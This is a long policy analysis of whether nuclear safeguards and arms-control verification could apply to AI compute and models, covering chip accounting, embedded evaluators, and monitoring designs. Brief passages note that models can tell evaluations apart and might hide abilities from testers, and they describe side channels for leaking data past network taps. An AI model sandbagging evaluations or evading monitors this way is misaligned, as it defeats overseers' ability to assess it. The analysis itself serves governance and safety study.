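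Anthropic's experience already shows how hard such a threshold is to apply. In August 2026 it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR read the private version of Anthropic's report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. By early November Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 hardly matters for safety, but it can decide whether a company has to act, and in this case Anthropic did the measuring itself.

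Measurement is also getting harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report this for AI research skills in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). In work that appears in METR's notes, Uzay Girit and colleagues found that recent models can increasingly distinguish tests of their behaviour from tests of their ability, often because the setting looks fake. A model that can tell which kind of test it is taking could adjust its answers.

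Capability thresholds have changed what companies do. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both activated stronger protections against biological misuse before confirming that their models had crossed the thresholds, because they could no longer rule it out. They could not have determined when to do this from the amount of compute used in training.

### Which thresholds a regulator could use

Criticality fails as a model for controlling self-accelerating AI. The feedback may well become self-sustaining at some point, but nobody can measure that point nearly well enough to stop just short of it. This would change if several companies published how fast they improved their algorithms with staff and chips held constant, and outside analysts could agree on the result.

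The reproduction number *transfers with changes* to AI that copies itself. Blocking accounts and fixing software flaws would take the place of immunity. Defenders have used similar methods against computer worms, but these methods are untested against an outbreak of self-copying AI. The verdict would change to *fails* if models could run on ordinary home computers, or if they found new routes for spreading faster than defenders closed the old ones.

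A state crosses a strategic threshold when it acquires its first nuclear weapon. Today's AI has no equivalent threshold, because each advance increases a state's power gradually and rivals follow within months. That would change if one state gained a lead that let it disarm another, and it might change if AI progress began to sustain its own acceleration at only one developer.

A FLOP limit *fails* as a mark of where danger begins. The legal threshold *transfers with changes* as a way to choose which developers must report to a government, because training compute can replace kilograms of material as long as officials update the number and can add models below it. The threshold would stop working even for this purpose if many of the most capable models fell below it.

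Capability thresholds are the best substitute for a natural threshold, and they *transfer with changes* when they are meant to trigger safeguards early. They would fail if models learned to hide their abilities from testers, or if companies kept deciding for themselves whether they had crossed a threshold.

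## Nuclear safeguards inspection applied to data centres

A government that requires developers to report their training runs needs somebody to check the reports. Most people who want an international body for this have the IAEA in mind as a model. Some of the IAEA's inspection tools would work on anything that comes in countable pieces, while others depend on the physics of uranium and plutonium.

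### How the IAEA checks a state

States that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons agree to safeguards on all their nuclear material. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had some kind of safeguards agreement in force in June 2025. A state first declares its material to the agency, along with the design of every plant that handles it. Plant operators then record each delivery and shipment, and the state sends regular reports to the agency.

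About once a year the operator measures everything in the plant. Inspectors compare the operator's list with what they find. They count containers, weigh some of them, measure radiation and send small samples to a laboratory. This is material accountancy, and it uses one equation:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for.

Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. A broken seal shows that someone may have opened a container, and cameras record movements around storage areas and doors, so inspectors don't have to measure everything again. The agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". How often inspectors visit depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into a bomb. The agency usually aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within a month and of low-enriched uranium within a year.

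Inspectors also wipe surfaces for uranium particles, which can reveal undeclared enrichment. The Additional Protocol, an optional agreement from 1997, gives them broader access. Its principal author, Laura Rockwood, explains in RFE/RL's *The IAEA Faces a New Nuclear Puzzle Inside Iran* (2026) that it covers the whole fuel cycle, including the workshops that make centrifuges. If inspectors know roughly how many centrifuges a country can make, they can ask where they all are.

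If a state breaks the rules, the IAEA's board of 35 governments can refer it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them. Those five are also the nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they accept inspection only at selected facilities, under voluntary agreements. India, Israel and Pakistan accept inspection only for particular items, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, two of those five permanent members, so an AI inspectorate would have to start where the IAEA has the least experience.

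### Balancing the books for plutonium and for chips

Inspectors judge a discrepancy against the significant quantity, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich further. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* warns against treating these figures as the minimum for a bomb. They mean that inspectors cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb with roughly that much material.

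Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly what Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to extract. Much of the plutonium is dissolved in liquid that moves through tanks and pipes, so nobody can measure it exactly. A measurement error of 1 per cent comes to

8,000 kg × 0.01 = 80 kg, and 80 ÷ 8 = 10 significant quantities.

The accounts could thus be wrong by ten bombs' worth of material even if nobody has taken anything. If the standard error is 80 kilograms and inspectors accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, a theft must be about 3.3 × 80 = 264 kilograms for them to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it.

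Monthly material balances help because a month's plutonium is about 667 kilograms, and a 1 per cent measurement error on that is less than a significant quantity. But a thief could still take a little each month, and an instrument that always reads slightly high will repeat its error in every balance. This is one reason the agency also needs seals and cameras.

Now suppose that a company starts the year with 100,000 AI chips, receives 20,000, ships out 15,000 and has 104,600 at the end:

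100,000 + 20,000 − 15,000 − 104,600 = 400.

Exactly 400 chips are missing. The calculation has no measurement error, because chips come in whole numbers and carry serial numbers.

Judging whether 400 missing chips matter is harder, because nobody has agreed on a significant quantity for chips. In the earlier example, 3,200 B200s took 180 days to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run, so 400 would take almost four years. But if better methods keep halving the compute needed for a given ability every eight months, then in two years 400 chips will achieve what 3,200 achieve now. An AI inspectorate would have to keep lowering its significant quantity, whereas the IAEA has used the same figures for decades.

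The missing chips may also have broken. While training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty chips in 54 days. At that rate, a company with 100,000 chips would have about 17 such faults a day. Many of these chips would need only a restart or a repair. Inspectors would have to see the scrapped ones, because otherwise the company could blame any shortage on broken chips.

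A dishonest company could instead fill the gap with dummies, as the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly did. Inspectors could catch this without testing every machine. If 400 of 105,000 declared chips are fake, the chance that *n* random tests miss them all is

(1 − 400 ÷ 105,000)ⁿ,

which falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 785. Each test would make the chip do a calculation that a dummy could not. IAEA inspectors use similar sampling when they check large numbers of nuclear fuel items. They also have to watch for borrowing, in which an operator moves material from one site to another ahead of the inspectors. A company could do this with chips too, so inspectors would have to visit its sites at the same time or mark the chips they had already counted.

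Seals would work less well. Technicians dealing with 17 faults a day would have to break them constantly, so watching the doors would be more practical. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, an article by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari from Uppsala University in Sweden, describes a precedent. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left to make sure none carried a banned missile.

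Inspectors could count every chip correctly and still not know what the chips computed. A chip can train a forbidden model while sealed in a rack, whereas plutonium cannot be made into a bomb while it stays in a sealed store. Inspectors therefore need other methods to check what chips are used for without exposing the owner's secrets.

### Twenty-four tools, tried on AI

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, avoids the general question of whether the world needs an IAEA for AI, and asks which of the agency's tools could be useful. Krawec lists 24 tools and sorts them by where the information comes from: the state itself, the agency's own inspections, or other sources such as news reports. For each tool, Krawec looks for a counterpart in the development of models and another in compute. The ratings rest on four questions:

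- How complex would the tool be technically?
- Would it require several countries to cooperate, or could one party build it alone?
- Who would be willing and able to use it?
- Could it start within about a year, or would it take many years?

Krawec works through three tools in detail:

| IAEA tool | AI version | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System, a database of public information about nuclear programmes | A public database of model releases, company statements, patents and chip shipments | High |
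| Voluntary Reporting Scheme, through which states share more than they have to | Developers publish incidents, results of safety tests and summaries of the compute they used | Medium |
| Physical Inventory Listing, an itemised list of the nuclear material at a site | Data centre operators send a confidential list of their chips and other hardware to an international body | Low |

The database rates highly because nobody has to give permission for it. The IAEA's version searches the web automatically and adds new items twice a day. Software then tags each item by country and facility and estimates its relevance. Analysts check the entries for their assigned countries, which takes five minutes to an hour a day. Epoch AI's public records of chips and data centres already serve part of this purpose for AI.

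Krawec rates the tools by how easy they would be to introduce. Rating them by how well they would catch cheating might almost reverse the order. A company hiding a training run will not announce it in the news or volunteer it in a report. Of the three tools, only the hardware list gives inspectors a figure to check, and it rates lowest because no international body has the power to demand it. Krawec notes that the IAEA gets much of its confidence from comparing its sources with one another. A public database could be useful in the same way, for example by revealing a data centre missing from a company's list.

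### Inspectors who have to judge a model

Inspectors can count chips without knowing how to design them, but Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that nuclear inspection does not transfer to AI capabilities. Inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes even when the centrifuges' designers know more than they do, but to find out what a model can do, they must be about as capable as the model. Evaluations can also prove only that a model has an ability, never that it lacks one.

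The requirement that inspectors be as capable as the model is probably too strict. Evaluators can find many dangerous abilities in a model that surpasses them by setting problems with known answers or using another AI model to help with marking. Rost is right that ruling out an ability is much harder. If a model fails a test, it may lack the skill, the evaluator may have prompted it badly, or the model may be hiding what it can do.

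Skilled inspectors would also be expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international arms inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. But even at $1 million each, a hundred inspectors would cost $100 million a year, less than the $140 million estimated earlier for renting the chips for a single run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Keeping inspectors may be harder than paying them, since each would know the secrets of several companies that wanted to hire them.

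In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside inspectors of this kind ongoing access like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices, report incidents and study how it trains its models. Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. A team from METR started in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which also names the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. The company says that some of the relevant information would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive, so outsiders should examine it and publish their conclusions.

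Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions of METR's six-person team, Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. But it can require the team to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It required extensive removals from the report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to say that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic said the removals were meant to protect information that could help other developers move faster.

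Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says that an accountant with such ties would probably have to give up the audit.

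Like METR, the IAEA keeps much of what it learns confidential, so secrecy alone does not disqualify METR as an inspector. But the IAEA's confidential reports go to a board of 35 governments that can act on them, and METR has no such board. IAEA inspectors also enter under a treaty, while METR works inside Anthropic by invitation. A law could provide both the board and the right of entry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, now includes embedded evaluators in an outline for legislation.

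Other developers may not offer as much access without one. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September.

### The Uppsala proposal for an inspection body

Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new organisation to do the inspecting, rather than adding to the work of the IAEA, which already carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. They base their design on 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. When only two states signed a treaty, they nearly always inspected each other. Treaties with many members used an institution's inspectors in 47.4 per cent of cases, about ten times as often as two-party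 treaties did. Those institutions relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as much as states that inspected each other.

The proposed body would run a monitoring network that continuously collects data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and others when the data looked unusual or a member asked. Unusual computing activity would also trigger a challenge inspection automatically, without any government having to make an accusation. The automatic trigger addresses governments' reluctance to accuse a country that has a powerful ally.

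Triggering inspections automatically requires a reliable alarm, which nobody has built for data centres. If a network checked 1,000 sites every week and 1 per cent of checks raised a false alarm, it would trigger 520 needless inspections a year. The treaty data show how often negotiators chose each arrangement, which is some evidence of what governments will accept but little evidence of what catches cheats. Andersson Sundén and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether the United States and China would sign.

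They also point out that inspecting AI would need more judgement than inspecting chemical weapons, because the same cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons, whereas sarin has no civilian use. The 1997 rules for chemical weapons inspection still largely work, but AI inspectors would have to keep revising theirs because AI abilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months.

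### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Before 1991 Iraq passed its nuclear inspections. Inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre, Tuwaitha, to check the reactor fuel it had declared, and as late as November 1990 they found it all in place. Meanwhile Iraq was working secretly on uranium enrichment, partly with large electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the 1940s. It had also started a crash programme to extract bomb material from the same fuel the inspectors were checking. Outsiders learned the extent of this work only after Iraq lost the Gulf War.

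Iraq's nuclear material accounts balanced because they covered only what Iraq had declared. An AI company could likewise pass every chip count and train a forbidden model at an undeclared site. The Additional Protocol, which gave inspectors more power to look for undeclared nuclear activity, was largely a response to Iraq. An AI inspectorate would need similar powers from the start.

Inspectors in North Korea caught a false declaration. In 1992 the country said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single batch, but the age of the americium in the inspectors' samples pointed to several batches, so it had probably made more. North Korea refused to open two suspected waste sites, and in 1993 the IAEA's board referred it to the Security Council, which only urged it to comply. Under a deal with the United States, some inspectors stayed until North Korea expelled them in December 2002.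 The next month it announced its withdrawal from the treaty, which Rost notes any member may do on 90 days' notice, and in 2006 it tested a bomb. Governments failed to prevent the test even though they had fourteen years after the first evidence, and with AI they might have only months.

Iran is the most recent test of nuclear safeguards, and inspections there are currently failing. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. On 12 June Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit the next day. Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States later joined in. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors have still not seen the plant and do not know exactly where it is or whether it holds nuclear material.

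The agency can also no longer establish the amount, form or location of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). It estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent when the bombing began. That would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

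In June 2026 the IAEA board demanded access but did not refer the matter to the Security Council (Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026)). The same month, a memorandum between the United States and Iran provided for Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium under IAEA supervision, but the two governments publicly disagreed about whether Iran had accepted inspections. By mid-November Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in 2025. In the previous quarter they had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant, as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

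Four Western governments told the board that no technical obstacle kept the inspectors out, and accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran had argued in September that routine inspection was "materially impracticable" under continuous attack, according to *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression* (2026) from Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster. The war that began on 28 February 2026 had brought further strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran may be using the danger as an excuse, but a government that expects more bombing has an obvious reason to keep the location of its uranium secret from foreigners.

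The deterrence scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues has a serious problem because it combines inspections with threats to sabotage or bomb data centres. A state that fears an attack may refuse to admit inspectors, because their reports could help the attacker choose targets. Its rivals would then know less about its projects and might be more likely to attack based on a guess.

Iran's missing uranium also shows why inspectors need to know the starting stock. Matthew Sharp, a former White House official, told RFE/RL that inspectors should measure the uranium before Iran dilutes it. If they see only the diluted product, they cannot easily tell whether Iran has kept some back. AI inspectors would have a similar problem with chips already sold, including the hundreds of thousands that smugglers have probably moved to China. They could at least compare what they found with the factories' production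 records, whereas nobody has such records for uranium that Iran may have hidden.

### What a state would get in return

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) studies five international security agreements and draws lessons about enforcement and incentives to take part. In the nuclear case, the incentive is access to peaceful technology. Krawec mentions the IAEA's Technical Cooperation Programme, which offers members technology, material and training if they meet their safeguards obligations. The offer has not persuaded every state that wanted a bomb, and India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

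O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* would offer countries a share in the benefits of AI, and the form of that share affects how much a country would lose by leaving the agreement. A country that left could keep its chips or weights, but it would immediately lose access to any frontier model it used through a monitored service. Because chips become outdated after a few years, a promise of regular replacements would also give a country a reason to stay, much as the need for new fuel does for reactor operators.

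This bargain could work for most countries but offers little to the United States and China, which have their own frontier developers. They would mainly learn about each other's projects, as American inspectors did at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors did at a plant in Utah. The United States could also offer China more advanced chips in return for inspections, but that would strengthen the rival it wanted to restrain. Amodei wants to seek coordination with China while keeping export controls, which rule out that exchange.

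Companies have other motives. Krawec suggests that they may disclose more to avoid stricter laws, and Amodei says that responsible practices help to attract staff, which leads competitors to adopt the same practices. Both motives weaken when disclosure would harm the company. Governments could instead make inspection a condition of operating a large data centre, which would remove the need for a bargain with companies.

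### The verdict, tool by tool

Nuclear safeguards inspection *transfers with changes* to AI hardware and *fails* for the models themselves. The individual tools differ:

| Tool | Verdict | Evidence | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Transfers | Operators know what hardware they hold, and inspectors can check the list | Large numbers of chips from makers that keep no reliable records |
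| Material accountancy | Transfers with changes | Serial numbers replace measurements and give an exact count, but only of declared chips | Dangerous training runs that need only a few hundred chips |
| Seals and cameras | Transfers with changes | Frequent repairs make seals impractical, but inspectors can watch the doors | Trials in which operators smuggled chips past the cameras |
| Inspection of hardware | Transfers | Random tests can expose dummies, and inspectors need not understand the models | Dummies that pass the tests, or companies that lend chips between sites unnoticed |
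| Inspection of models | Fails | Evaluators cannot prove that an ability is absent, and resident evaluators have no legal right to stay | A reliable way to rule out dangerous abilities, and a law that guarantees access |
| Environmental sampling | Fails | Training leaves no physical trace like uranium particles | A record of past computation that the owner could not erase |
| Additional Protocol | Transfers with changes | Chip factories and sellers take the place of centrifuge workshops | A large second supply of chips outside the inspectors' reach |
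| Referral to the Security Council | Fails | The United States and China could veto action against themselves | Penalties that need no vote there, such as an automatic halt to chip sales |

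## Verifying limits between rival states

IAEA safeguards check whether a state is secretly turning civilian nuclear material into bombs. Under arms control, the United States and the Soviet Union, which both openly had nuclear weapons, each checked whether the other was keeping to agreed limits. Panda and McKeon note that people who borrow from nuclear history for AI often don't distinguish these two kinds of verification. Safeguards cover civilian activity inside one state, whereas arms control lets rivals check each other under rules that they negotiate for each agreement. A limit on frontier training agreed between the United States and China would be arms control, and each country would have to let its main rival monitor computers that it may also use for military and intelligence work.

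### Why access is hard to agree on

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, draws on an explanation by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman of why arms control is so rare. Access that lets a state prove its compliance can also reveal weaknesses that its rival could exploit in a later war. In simplified form, an agreement is possible only if

least access that would satisfy the inspecting state ≤ most access that the inspected state would risk.

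In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to verify a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted its inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Soviet officials feared that the inspectors would spy. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven.

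Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not findings from seismology. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures, so compromising on five might not have produced a treaty. Later that year they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance. Both kept testing underground for more than 25 years.

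### Missiles, test explosions and germs

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how much intrusion rivals can accept. It banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one, so inspectors could not verify compliance just by watching the trucks. The forum post *If you can't trust then verify* describes how resident American inspectors X-rayed any container big enough to hold a banned missile. They could tell the two missiles apart by X-ray without learning everything about the permitted one. INF inspections ended in 2001. The United States later relied on its own intelligence when it accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and left the treaty in 2019.

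Test-ban monitoring eventually became much less intrusive as seismologists learned to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while an earthquake makes one block of rock slide past another, so an explosion produces weaker surface waves for its size. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a worldwide network of stations that record tremors, underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive particles. The network detected North Korea's small first test in 2006, and it reveals very little about a country's other military secrets. Good monitoring like this can make an agreement possible, but governments may still refuse it. The treaty has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

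The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no verification system. Its members spent years negotiating a protocol that would have required them to declare certain laboratories and factories, receive visits and accept investigations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would endanger company secrets and biodefence work without making cheating much easier to detect. Governments also disagreed about export controls, which some developing countries wanted to loosen.

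Biology itself made these disputes harder to settle. Daley cites work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that compares missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, stays in one place and has one obvious purpose. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or a weapon, and an inspector checking which may see valuable processes unrelated to weapons.

AI has features of both nuclear and pandemic risk. A large training cluster, like a missile silo, is easy to see, but one cluster may serve chatbots, scientific research and intelligence analysis, so inspecting what it is doing can reveal a great deal about that work.

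### What an AI inspector would have to check

Daley's test case is a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to declare in advance every training run above a set FLOP threshold and to let each other monitor those runs. This would be easier to accept than a ban because it would provide warning without stopping development.

Baker's 2023 review of nuclear treaties left open whether engineers could check chips without exposing secrets. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, take up that question and divide the problem into four checks:

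- The work that a data centre declares is the work it actually did.
- The declared work obeys the rules.
- Known data centres are not also doing large amounts of undeclared work.
- The state has no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

A cheat needs to defeat only one of these checks, so the system is about as strong as its weakest one. Satellites and chip records can help with the last check, although small sites and smuggled chips remain hard to find. The other three require evidence about what chips computed, which may include the developer's weights, data and training methods that a rival would most like to steal.

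### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each meant to provide evidence for all four checks on its own. The first uses security features inside AI chips. A chip would run only approved basic software and sign a record of its work, such as which model it trained and with what code and data. "Confidential computing", which keeps data encrypted except while an approved program uses it, would let inspectors test the model without seeing the weights.

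The security features on current chips are probably too easy to hack to verify limits between rival states. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of these features in 2024. Replacing 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost governments $120 billion. Chinese and American inspectors would also have to trust chips designed in each other's countries.

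The next two layers put the monitoring outside the chips. Network taps would copy a sample of the data that chips exchange, and sensors would measure power use and other physical signals. Inspectors could rerun random parts of the declared work on chips they trust to check that the results match. They would then compare the total declared work with the sensor readings to see whether the chips had done any undeclared work.

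Epoch AI projects that the largest training run would use 2.5 million H100-equivalents. At that scale, even a 1 per cent measurement error would leave 25,000 of them unaccounted for, enough to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about two months at the 8-bit speeds assumed earlier.

The last three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national spying, all of which rely on people. Google DeepMind's paper on its Gemini models lists 1,254 contributors, and Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529, so a state running a secret project of similar size would have to keep hundreds of people quiet. It could instead use a smaller, carefully chosen team, which becomes easier as AI does more of the research. These layers need little new technology, but nobody knows how reliably they would catch a determined government.

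### A data centre that both sides trust

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, starts from deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers can train large models across many small sites, that better methods quickly reduce the compute they need, and that an agreement has to cover even secret military uses.

The proposal relies on hashes, which are short strings that software calculates from files. Changing a single character of a file changes its hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. A developer that hands over a hash therefore commits itself to one exact version of the file without showing it to anyone.

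Under the Oxford proposal, each data centre would produce hashes of its code, data and results, using either confidential computing on the AI chips or new devices attached to the network. Both countries would also build and guard a neutral data centre. The inspected state would send encrypted data there, and computers would check the data against the earlier hashes and then run the agreed tests. Only the result would leave the centre, so the inspecting state could keep its test questions secret and the inspected state could keep its model secret.

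Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify limits on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner. They are much less hopeful about verifying limits on AI in weapons, because weapons move around and armed forces are unlikely to let a rival inspect them. A neutral data centre used for verification would handle both countries' most valuable AI secrets, so every capable intelligence agency would target it.

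### Fitting monitors to existing data centres

MIRI's design avoids a shared data centre, and it needs no chips that both countries trust. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a system that engineers could add to existing hardware:

1. Guards and inspectors make sure that a group of AI servers communicates with the outside only through monitored links.
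2. Taps on those links hash all the traffic and send the hashes to both states. The owner recalculates them to make sure that the taps have sent nothing else.
3. The owner keeps the original data, and the inspecting state later chooses some of the hashes at random.
4. The owner feeds the matching data into an isolated set of computers at its own site. One computer belongs to each side and at least one to a third party.
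5. Each computer repeats the work and checks it against the rules. A result leaves only if all of them agree.

Random sampling keeps the number of checks manageable, as it does in the search for dummy chips. If one piece of work in a thousand breaks the rules, 3,000 random checks have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation, however large the data centre. This assumes that the taps recorded everything and that checking a piece of work that breaks the rules always reveals the violation.

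A cheat might therefore try to get information past the taps, for example through radio signals or small changes in the power supply. Cankaya considers it realistic to hold such leaks below a few kilobits per second, but not to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, a 200-gigabyte model would take about fifty years to leak out. But the same leak could carry about five million tokens of text a day, at roughly 16 bits per token, so a secret project could still send out research results or instructions.

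The reverse leak is more serious because the inspecting state's computer handles the rival's weights, and even a few stolen bits could matter. Cankaya also treats false alarms as both a diplomatic and an engineering problem, because a mismatch may come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray.

The three designs differ in what they would deliver and when:

| Design | What it would prove | What it would reveal | What exists already | Time for the rest |
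|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues: six layers | Which models, code and data the chips used, with no large undeclared runs | Ideally only test results, though interviews could reveal more | Chip security features with known weaknesses, whistleblower schemes and spying | No date for the technical layers |
| Harack and colleagues: neutral data centre | That computing in data centres followed agreed rules | Hashes and test results | Confidential computing on some leading chips | Some monitoring devices in months, the full system in a few years |
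| Cankaya: retrofit | That sampled work matched the owner's claims and obeyed the rules | Hashes, with pointers to suspicious data | Network taps, fibre splitters and one-way links | Weeks or months to install, but no date for finishing the research |

All these times assume that governments make a serious effort. Cankaya wants the retrofit to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps on a data centre's outside links should cost less than 0.01 per cent of the site, or under $1 million for a $10 billion data centre. Monitoring a large training run is harder, because the chips exchange far more data with each other than with the outside world. Inspectors would have to seal off the cluster or tap its internal links as well.

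### What the first experiments found

Some of the parts needed for verification are beginning to work in the laboratory. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured the electric current that an AI chip drew while idle, training a model and running one (inference). Software learned the normal pattern of the declared work and looked for departures from it. When Kimpson hid training by alternating it with declared inference, the software caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours when the chip did only the declared work.

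That false alarm rate would be far too high for a large cluster. If each of 32,000 chips had its own sensor and the rate stayed the same, inspectors would receive about 87,000 false alarms a day. But a single alarm is little evidence about the true rate, and inspectors could wait for several sensors to agree. Recording normal work is a greater weakness, because if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the software can learn to treat training as normal and miss later training.

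*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) instead uses power readings to estimate the most hidden computing that could be taking place. This requires less trust in the operator but gives only an upper limit. The paper also notes that monitoring inside the chips depends on tamper-resistant equipment and certified software that do not yet exist. Ansari likewise judges that confidential computing needs more research before governments could rely on it to check AI work.

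Larger trials have started. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes both its failures and its successes. These descriptions come from the developers themselves, and the trials cover only a few racks, not a cluster that a hostile government controls.

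### Why better monitoring may not help

Daley argues that improving one part of verification can make another part worse. Software that is better at spotting a forbidden training run is also better at learning other things from the same data. A series of harmless-looking reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how often its chips fail. A rival could combine these reports with satellite images and job advertisements to estimate when the next model will be ready. It could also store the data and analyse them years later with better AI.

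A state that fears spying will hand over less data. The other side is then less certain about compliance and asks for more access, and opponents of the agreement at home can cite the uncertainty to demand even more. Granting that access increases the fear of spying. In Daley's account, a technically better monitor can therefore leave less room for an agreement.

Test-ban monitoring suggests that this cycle is not inevitable. As seismology improved, governments could learn more from outside a country and had less need for inspections inside it. But seismic data reveal little besides the explosion, whereas computing records contain many other secrets. The MIRI design would avoid some leakage by keeping the original data at the owner's site, but it could not stop intelligence agencies from combining the results with what they already knew.

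Daley wants designers to test how much each monitoring system reveals, including when someone asks it many questions or combines its answers with other information. The inspected state should also be able to see what the system collected and kept. Daley accepts that it is still conjecture whether any system can meet this standard against a powerful government.

### Whether auditors could do the job now

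*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that greater access can often replace technology that does not yet exist. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. The chips' owner could also let them see some of the code for a limited time, to help them recognise different kinds of computing work.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a further measure that needs no access to code. Engineers could divide a cluster into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little data, but the groups could not efficiently train one large model together. Inspectors would check the cables rather than the computations. The measure suits a promise not to train at all, but would be much less useful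 under an agreement that permits some large training runs and forbids others.

Human auditors who examine the computations themselves pose a harder problem, because they remember what they see. The legal publication Lawfare points out that all sides can inspect a piece of code and confirm that it keeps only the data it needs, which nobody can do with a human inspector. It describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran jointly inspected code on private data from more than one organisation. The three were willing partners, so the demonstration gives little evidence of what would happen if one of them attacked the system.

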